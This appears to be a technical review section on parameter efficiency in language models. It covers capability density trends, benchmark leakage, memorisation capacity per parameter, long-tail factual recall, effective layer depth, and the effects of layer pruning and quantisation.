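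Later evidence from a different method also shows progress at constant size, but the gains varied greatly between benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given size and date. Its data run from 2022 to March 2026 and include models trained further after pretraining. At 13 billion parameters, the estimated score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

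### What a rising density shows

In February 2024, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier with about three times as many parameters. A model with seven billion parameters could evidently have performed better than Mistral 7B did. Capability density can therefore reveal unused potential in older models, which accuracy per parameter cannot. It gives only a lower limit on that potential, because nobody knows how much better a future model of the same size will be.

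A higher density may come from more training alone. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 29 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 3.6 without any improvement in design or text quality. Benjamin and Lawrence, in the forum post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, also ask whether the trend reflects only developers using more and more compute on small models.

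Zhang and colleagues' results support that explanation for part of the trend. When they held training compute constant instead of size, the best attainable scores barely changed between periods on four of six benchmarks, including BBH and MMLU-Pro. Mathematics was the main exception. Limits fitted to models from before April 2025 also held for most of the 2,400 other models they tested, some released as late as March 2026. On many tasks, then, developers seem to have improved small models largely by training them with more compute, and so more energy. For factual recall, however, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found no improvement over time at a given size.

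Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point of score, even though doubling density every 3.5 months should quickly reduce the energy needed for a given score. A model with half the parameters uses much less energy per generated token, but newer reasoning models generate more tokens, which partly explains the result. Xiao and colleagues suggest calculating density for models that reason at length by comparing the operations used to answer instead of parameter counts.

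### Leaked questions, teachers and reference models

Leaked test questions inflate benchmark scores and therefore density. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models for leaked questions from 20 benchmarks, including four of the five used to derive the Densing Law. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 9% of MBPP and 7% of MMLU.

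When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions even without memorising them. On the invented accuracy curve, going from 68.6% to 85.2% would multiply density by 2.8, the same increase as five months of the reported trend.

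These models are newer than those used to derive the Densing Law, so they don't show that leakage caused the trend. Constant leakage would raise densities without changing the doubling time, but growing leakage would make progress look faster. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, though they acknowledge that many developers mix similar data into pretraining. The trend is also sensitive to individual models because it follows the best one at each date.

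A model can also score well because it has practised a type of task, even if it hasn't seen the test questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which trains every model on the task before scoring it. In one check for leaked questions, Zhang and colleagues compared models released before and after the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The later models did not score significantly higher on it than predicted from their results on an older mathematics test, although a modest effect remains possible.

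In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another objection is that the small model's density leaves out the parameters and energy that the larger model needed. That matters for the total resources used, but the small model's own parameters still produce the score. Distillation also doesn't guarantee a high density. Of the pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. Their comparison doesn't cover models that learned from text written by larger ones during ordinary pretraining.

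Benjamin and Lawrence also object that the reference family consists of tiny in-house models, though they do not work out how much this matters. If every reference model needed twice as many parameters for the same score, all densities would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But suppose raising a score from 70% to 75% takes twice the parameters in one reference family and four times in another. Measured against the second family, the same improvement would count as two doublings of density instead of one, so the doubling time would be shorter. Xiao and colleagues themselves note that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

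The density calculation becomes unstable when models score close to the maximum on a benchmark. On the invented curve, going from 75% to 78% takes 19% more parameters, while going from 94% to 97% takes ten times as many. A few leaked or mislabelled questions could therefore change a strong model's density severalfold. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing benchmarks as models approach the maximum score.

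### Size within one generation

The core hypothesis behind capability density, as Tsinghua University describes it, is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if their developers made them in the same way. Measured density does not rise or fall steadily with size. In the Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model is denser than the 27-billion one, but the 2-billion one is less dense. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are less dense than Llama 3.1 8B, from which Meta derived them.

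Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time but did not have the highest density. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to limited compute and data, which usually prevent developers from fully optimising the training of very large models. If they are right, the low density results from incomplete training rather than a limit on how many parameters a model can use.

Density can also differ between model sizes because the reference models are all trained on the same amount of text. With a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives models trained on 36 trillion a density of 1.6 at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 at 8 billion and about 60 at 70 billion. In this formula, the extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every size, but a large reference model needs far more additional parameters to match that reduction. The Densing Law's formula has different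 constants, so its densities need not rise in this way. Still, density is more reliable for comparing models of similar size from different years than for comparing small and large models from the same year. The density of a mixture-of-experts model also depends on whether one divides by total or active parameters. Using active parameters would raise the density of the largest Qwen3 model almost elevenfold.

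The apparent benefit of adding parameters beyond a certain size depends on the test. The best 13-billion-parameter models score 94% on hard mathematics problems, so a larger model has little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, where the best models of that size score 52%, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models kept a clear lead, and they estimated that added size helped more in 2026 than at the start of their data.

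## How much information each parameter stores

Capability density is a measure of parameter use based on a model's test scores. Researchers can also measure directly how much information the parameters store. They train a model to memorise material that it cannot work out or guess, count the bits it has learned, and divide by the number of parameters. The highest value a model reaches is its storage capacity, in bits per parameter.

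### Counting stored bits

Random strings suit this measurement better than ordinary text because a model can learn nothing from them except the strings themselves. A model that predicts an ordinary sentence well may have memorised it, or may have learned how the language works. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used strings of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from a list of 2,048. Recording one choice among 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a whole string carries 704 bits.

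A model that gives probability p to the correct token needs −log₂ p bits to record it. A model that has stored nothing about the string needs 11 bits per token. If training raises the probability of each correct token to one half, the model needs only 1 bit per token, so it has stored the other 10, or 640 bits for the 64-token string. The same calculation gave less than 0.25 bits per string for strings that were not in the models' training data.

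Researchers find the limit by adding strings until the total information stored stops rising. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights (here 197,000) attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It stored 620,000 bits when the strings carried 1.4 million bits, and 653,000 when they carried 5.8 million.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) instead generated biographies of invented people in *Physics of Language Models*, choosing each detail at random from a list. The birth city is one of 200, which takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and the birth date is one of 67,200, which takes 16.0. With university, field of study, employer and pronoun, the details total 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The count covers only the words that state these facts. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of one half has stored 6.6 of the city's 7.6 bits.

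The researchers trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wordings, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the facts they had stored to answer questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models at the very limit of their capacity.

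At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of information. Its weights take up eight times as much space, 16 gigabytes, when each is stored in 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that even 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

### Why the figures differ

Tan and colleagues took their method from Morris and colleagues, who studied models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and in May 2025 estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other experiments give much lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026). Song and Ye trained small two-layer models to memorise one random label for each short input (*How Large Must a Model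 Be to Grok?*, 2026).

| Study | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random token strings | 1 million steps | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | random token strings | 16,000 steps | 3.04 |
| Tan and colleagues | random token strings | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
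| Nguyen and colleagues | random strings of bits | some strings far more often than others | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | several sizes of data set | 0.785 |

Training time explains part of the spread. The figure from Tan and colleagues rose by 30% between 16,000 and 256,000 steps and was still increasing slowly at the end. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, many strings appeared rarely. Judging by their settings, the 12-layer models were trained on the most common string about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. Nguyen and colleagues also used one fixed learning rate without tuning it for each model.

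The estimate also depends on how "memorised" is defined. Nguyen and colleagues count a string once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, so they leave out half-learned strings. Tan and colleagues count every bit, and their totals are highest when a model has learned only part of the material. One adapter on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stored 98% of the information in 800 strings and 54% of the information in 3,200, which is more than twice as many bits. With biographies, the model also uses capacity to learn the sentences around the facts, which the count leaves out. None of these experiments varied all the conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

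### Capacity grows in proportion to size

The experiments agree much better on how capacity changes with size. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a power law and found an exponent of about 1 for both their one-layer and 12-layer models. Song and Ye fitted a straight line, with 0.785 bits per parameter plus a constant of 625 bits. The biography experiments found 2 bits per parameter across a 500-fold range of sizes, whether models were deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

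A model with ten times the parameters therefore stores about ten times as much information. Measured by information stored per parameter, larger models use their parameters as well as smaller ones do. Unlike accuracy, stored information has no built-in ceiling, because a researcher can always generate more random facts. The main weakness of the evidence is that the largest biography model had only 0.5 billion parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the largest open models.

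The amount of information a mixture-of-experts model can store is also proportional to its size, if one counts all its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts per layer that uses 8.8% of its weights for each token. It could store about 1.5 bits per parameter, and a dense model could store only 1.3 times as much. Counting only the active parameters would give about 17 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits a weight normally occupies.

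Results are mixed on whether some kinds of weights store more information than others. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 weights each and found that those on feed-forward blocks stored 3.06 bits per weight, while those on attention blocks stored 2.03. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed all feed-forward blocks from their models, capacity per parameter hardly changed after 1,000 exposures. With only 100 exposures, removing the blocks reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so attention weights seem able to store facts but slower to learn them.

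### The narrowest model that can memorise a set

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears to contradict proportional growth. The researchers looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training settings thoroughly and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an object. For example, "Paris" and "capital of" link to "France".

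As the sets grew from 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width rose only from about 3 to 19. The best fit was logarithmic:

width = 2.756 × ln(facts + 80.6) − 10.09

The number of weights in the attention and feed-forward blocks grows with the square of the width. It therefore grows with the square of a logarithm, far more slowly than the number of facts.

However, this count leaves out the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and relation. The largest set has 16,640 entities and 3 relations, so at a width of 19 the table has about 316,000 parameters, while the rest of the model has 4,617. Identifying a fact's object among 16,640 possibilities takes 14 bits, so the whole set contains about 700,000 bits. That would be about 150 bits per parameter without the table, more than an ordinary weight could hold, but it is 2.2 with the table included. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04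 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. With all parameters counted, their result is consistent with proportional growth and close to the biography figure.

A second experiment of theirs supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the vocabulary size. The model needed a width of 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation, and a width of 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations. Capacity calculated from these widths was about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, although the table's share of the parameters fell from 99% to 26%.

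The study also shows how much training settings can distort an exponent. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts, with an exponent of about 1.5.

### Capacity and use

A model may not fill its capacity. The published settings for the larger biography sets imply that reaching 2 bits took roughly 3,000 to 3,500 training tokens per parameter. Tan and colleagues used about 240 tokens per parameter to reach 3.04 bits and about 3,800 to reach 3.95. The Chinchilla formula's compute-optimal ratio is only about 20. A large model trained at that ratio probably leaves much of its capacity unfilled, whereas Qwen3 8B, with 4,500 tokens per parameter, may have had enough training text to fill most of its capacity. This comparison is rough because ordinary text repeats some facts millions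 of times and mentions others once.

Song and Ye found that the number of passes over a dataset needed to memorise it grew exponentially with the fraction of the model's capacity it fills. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half. In the second case, doubling the model's size would cut the number of passes 16-fold. Each pass would take twice as many operations, so the total number of operations would fall eightfold. Spare capacity therefore saves training energy in this setting, though the models were tiny and the labels random.

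When Song and Ye replaced the random labels with answers to an arithmetic task, smaller models learned the underlying rule without first memorising the examples, even when they had enough capacity to memorise them all.

Other text in the training data can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on text in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. When the model saw each useful biography 100 times, the other biographies cut its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2, because the marker identified the text worth storing. When the other seven eighths instead repeated a small set of facts many times, the capacity for useful facts did not fall.

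In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text and found that stored knowledge no longer grew in proportion to model size. At a fixed mixture, models below a certain size memorized almost none of the biographies, while somewhat larger ones memorized most of them. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a fifth of its training text, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. The model had enough capacity, since all 320,000 biographies would fill roughly a tenth of it at 2 bits per parameter if they carry as many bits as those of Allen-Zhu and Li.

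Gu and colleagues explain this by marginal value. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so it favours whatever reduces that loss most for each additional unit of capacity. In a small model, that is learning the general patterns of web text. As a model grows, the gains from web text shrink, and at some size learning the biographies reduces the loss more for the same capacity. A model's total capacity can therefore grow steadily with size while its knowledge of one subject appears suddenly.

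### Factual recall in released models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* extends the question to released models and real facts. Its author, Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author), assembled 1,400 questions, many of them obscure, such as when a bridge opened or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Nobody can deduce such answers, so a model that gives them must have stored them. Li used six models of increasing strength to sort the questions into seven tiers, according to the weakest model that answered each one correctly. A model's score is the average of its accuracy in each tier. An audit later removed 89 ambiguous questions.

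Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. A linear fit to the logarithm of parameter count accounts for 91% of the variation in score. For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation and active parameters for 41%, which fits the finding that all the experts store facts.

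This regularity comes partly from how Li built the test. Five of the six sorting models have known sizes, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model answered and a stronger one missed. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve centred on a different size, and the average of evenly spaced S-curves is close to a straight line. A different mix of easy and hard questions could change the slope. Still, the relation is similar (R² = 0.90) for ten models with published scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions.

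Li then tested whether newer models know more facts at the same size. If factual knowledge followed the reported trend in capability density, doubling every 3.5 months, the score at a fixed size would rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Even at the upper end of that interval, the density of facts would grow by about 80% a year, compared with the elevenfold yearly increase implied by the trend in capability density. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Better training seems to have improved reasoning in models of a given size far more than their memory for obscure facts.

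Refusals could hide some progress, because the test counts "I don't know" as wrong. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which would imply that the model shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also refuse more often, the test would understate how much knowledge they store. The results also depend on questions from one author, a quarter of which are about computer scientists, and on marking by one AI model.

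The method also gives only rough estimates of the size of closed models, with a 90% range of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate is of little use for calculating how much energy the model uses to produce an answer, because the range is so wide and the number of active parameters is unknown.

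### Why linear storage gives logarithmic accuracy

The amount of information a model stores grows in proportion to its number of parameters, N, while its scores on factual questions grow with the logarithm of N. These trends are consistent because texts mention a few facts very often and most facts very rarely, a pattern known as a long tail.

Suppose there are a billion facts, and the fact of rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k. The second most common fact then appears half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. A model learns the most common facts first and stops when it is full. Its score depends on how a test chooses its questions:

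| Facts the model can hold | Score if questions follow how often texts mention facts | Score if every fact is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 78% | 1% |
| 100 million | 89% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, each tenfold increase in capacity adds about 11 percentage points, because the additional facts are more numerous but each comes up less often. Scores behave in much the same way on a test like Li's, which has equal numbers of questions at each level of obscurity. If a test asked about every fact with equal probability, the score would grow in proportion to capacity. The string frequencies in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment followed the 1/k pattern, and the models memorised the strings roughly in order of frequency, up to a rank proportional to their parameter count.

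Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found the same dependence on frequency in real training text. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. Human annotators did best on the questions about the rarest facts, so those questions were not harder in themselves. To test whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on those questions dropped, especially where there had been many documents.

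How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often texts mention that particular fact. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened. Li found that for well-known institutions and places, models gave the name correctly 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

Enlarging a model is therefore a very inefficient way to teach it rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with log N (R² = 0.98). By extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to answer such questions competitively. They got better results by letting a model look up relevant documents.

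## Layer use, pruning and compression

The number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its parameters, but the weights do more than store facts. Researchers have also measured how much each layer contributes to an answer, and how many layers or weights they can remove before the answers get worse. Some results suggest that models underuse their later layers. Others show that those layers matter for tasks the earlier tests left out.

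### How to test a layer

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the list:

list after the layer = list before + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add to the stream, researchers can easily measure one layer's update or leave it out.

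One test compares the length of a layer's update with the length of the stream. An update a tenth as long as the stream can change the stream's direction by at most 6 degrees. Another test compares their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a value near zero means it adds something new, and a negative value means it erases something.

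Researchers can also skip a layer and measure how much this changes the later layers' outputs and the final prediction. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

### What the later layers do

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applied these tests to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly using school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the updates dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same point, the updates switched from mostly erasing to mostly strengthening.

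Updates inevitably shrink somewhat relative to the stream, because the stream gets longer as they add up. If all updates had equal length and were at right angles to one another, their relative size would fall by about 30% between the middle of the model and the end. That decline would be gradual, so it does not explain the sharp drop.

A layer can affect the prediction of the next token, and it can also produce intermediate results that attention blocks use when the model processes later tokens. Csordás and colleagues tested these two uses separately by skipping layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model for earlier tokens only, the later tokens hardly changed. But skipping it for the current token changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The logit lens showed intermediate predictions approaching the final one from around the middle of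 the model onwards. The first half therefore seems to gather and combine information, while the second half adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

In tests by Csordás and colleagues, models did not rely more on later layers for harder problems. The average position of the influential layers did not depend on the difficulty of mathematics problems or on the number of facts needed in a row to answer a question, although the tests used only 20 examples per level.

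This may result from how the models were trained, since other transformers do use more layers for harder problems. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a reasoning task. The effect was strongest when the fine-tuning was not designed to preserve the models' general language ability.

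Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model performs computations that a shallower one lacks. They trained linear formulas to predict the stream at each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. However, even the best matches were imperfect, and the part that the smaller model cannot predict could include new computation. Among 132 open base models, deeper ones scored higher, even after accounting for other differences in scale.

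### The share of layers in use

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used these tests to measure effective depth in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building up its answer to refining it, and they locate this layer in three ways. The first method finds the point where updates turn from erasing to strengthening. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the gap between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap by more than 30% with the final five.

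The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over three tasks.

| Model | Layers | By direction of updates | By prediction gap | By top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

By the first measure, the share of layers after the switch is roughly constant, so their number grows with depth, from about 9 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more ineffective layers. The two logit-lens measures do not support this. The number of layers after the switch falls from about 5 in the smallest model to 4 in the largest by the prediction gap, and from about 4 to 3 by the overlap.

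Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One of them, the prediction gap, puts the share of effective layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 0.07 on one task and 0.89 on another. The share does not clearly fall as models grow on any of the measures.

The study also found no consistent difference between ordinary models and versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning models apparently get better results by writing more tokens rather than by processing each token more deeply.

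### Why a low effective depth need not mean waste

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth differently, as the number of distinct states the stream passes through. For a model with L layers,

D = L ÷ (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the stream at layers k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If all layers had unrelated states, every ρ(k) would be 0 and D would equal L. If all the states were the same, D would be 1.

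In practice, D cannot come close to L for the residual stream, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size and the updates have nothing in common. The similarity between layers i and j is then i/j, so layers 10 and 20 have a similarity of 0.5. In a model with four layers, the six pairs have similarities of 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3. The weighted sum in the formula is this total divided by L, or 0.75, so D is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6.

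For L layers, the same calculation gives D = 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. A 64-layer model in which no layer repeated any work would have an effective depth of 1.97. Dividing that by 64 would wrongly suggest that the model uses only 3% of its layers.

Gahtan and colleagues measured D for sixteen models on 10,000 passages of web text. In fifteen of the models, D was 21% to 44% lower than this reference value. Five of the sixteen are shown here.

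| Model | Layers | Reference, 2L/(L + 1) | Measured D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 24 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 |

Gemma 3 12B is the exception, but it also falls below the reference when the calculation gives every token's state the same length. Gahtan and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to updates that resemble one another. They don't interpret it as a count of unused layers, and results from untrained models support their caution. With random weights, Llama 3.1 8B has a D of about 1.1 and Qwen3.5 27B about 1.4, close to the results for trained models.

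This argument undermines claims of waste based on how similar the residual stream is from one layer to the next. It doesn't apply to the layer-skipping tests, which measure what happens when a layer's update is missing.

Layers that do similar work can still be useful. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers estimate the same overall change to the residual stream, each with its own error, and that adding their updates averages out the errors. Similarly, averaging ten readings from an imprecise thermometer gives a better estimate than averaging five, even though losing any one reading makes little difference.

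If the errors are independent, their combined size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of layers. Near its minimum, loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss should be inversely proportional to depth. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of about 200 Chinchilla training runs with separate terms for width and depth. The depth term fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with −1. They consider this use of depth inefficient but robust, and suggest that new designs could use layers more efficiently. They cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent.

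### Removing layers

Layer pruning deletes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. Csordás and colleagues cite a study by Gromov and colleagues that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a knowledge test. Removing those layers did harm the model's performance on mathematics.

One scoring method can miss damage that another detects on the same test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B one at a time and tested the models on MMLU. When the score depended only on which option the model gave the highest probability, removing a layer did little harm unless it was one of the first few. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in the score. On the mathematics problems in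 GSM8K, removing any one of several layers of Qwen3 8B lowered accuracy by around 50 percentage points.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether further training can repair the damage from removing layers. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned each pruned model on answers written by the full model. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer.

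Fine-tuning directly on GSM8K training problems did not close the gap:

| Model | Full model | Pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Errors building up in long answers do not fully explain the failures. Shrestha and colleagues gave the pruned models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Even then, removing a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. Removing other layers damaged the ability to close brackets in code, while summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before.

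Their main experiments used a single GPU and a modest amount of data, so more training might recover more of the lost performance. They also examined a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had removed half of its layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. After some fine-tuning, it kept 49% of the original GSM8K score.

The method researchers use to choose layers also affects which ones look dispensable. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that removing middle layers harmed general text prediction less than removing deep layers did, but removing deep layers seemed to preserve more of what specific tasks need. *No Free Swap* (2026) tested redundancy by replacing one layer with a copy of another and by swapping two layers, and found that the two tests can give conflicting results.

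### Do larger models tolerate more compression?

Other methods keep all the layers but simplify the weights. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. If models hold only about 2 bits of facts per parameter, some quantisation should be possible without losing knowledge. If larger models had a larger share of idle weights, we would expect them to tolerate more compression.

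*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) tested this on more than 1,500 quantised versions of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The increase in loss from quantisation fits the formula

added loss = 0.017 × D^0.53 ÷ (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

where D is again the number of training tokens, N leaves out the embedding table and P is the number of bits per weight. For the same training text, a model with ten times the parameters suffers 41% less added loss. But developers usually train larger models on more text. If both grow tenfold, the added loss doubles, so by this formula larger compute-optimal models tolerate quantisation less well than smaller ones.

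For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, 4-bit weights would add a predicted 0.2 nats to the loss. That is about five times the reduction the Chinchilla formula predicts from doubling the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Results for newer models and other methods are less regular. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, compressed twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the same compression setting, the change in loss differed by two orders of magnitude between models, and the skill that suffered most also varied. In a separate set of Pythia models, using the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the starting loss to predict pruning damage reduced the prediction error by about 40% for mathematics and code, but increased it for question answering.

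Cheng and colleagues found that the same form of their pruning formula for mathematics and code worked on a second model family, but they had to fit new coefficients. The formula can therefore predict damage within a family, but it isn't a general law relating a model's size to its tolerance for pruning. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise fits a power law to performance after pruning, with exponents that depend on the task. By its figures, pruning a quarter of a model would leave 81% of its language-modelling performance but only about half of its question-answering performance.

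Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a case where larger models recover less well from losing attention heads. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". A few attention heads find the right name and raise its score. In each of six Pythia models, the researchers switched off enough of these heads to take 0.5 points off the right name's lead over the wrong one. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but three quarters of the loss remained in the model with 12 billion.

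This doesn't necessarily mean the small model had more spare parts. Some of its other heads normally lower the score of the name that the first group finds, and they lowered it less once that group's signal weakened. The larger model had little of this suppression. The finding is also compatible with the Pythia quantisation formula, since quantising to a given number of bits may do less initial damage to a larger model, even if that model repairs less of it. Gupta and colleagues studied one narrow skill in older models, so the result may not hold more widely.

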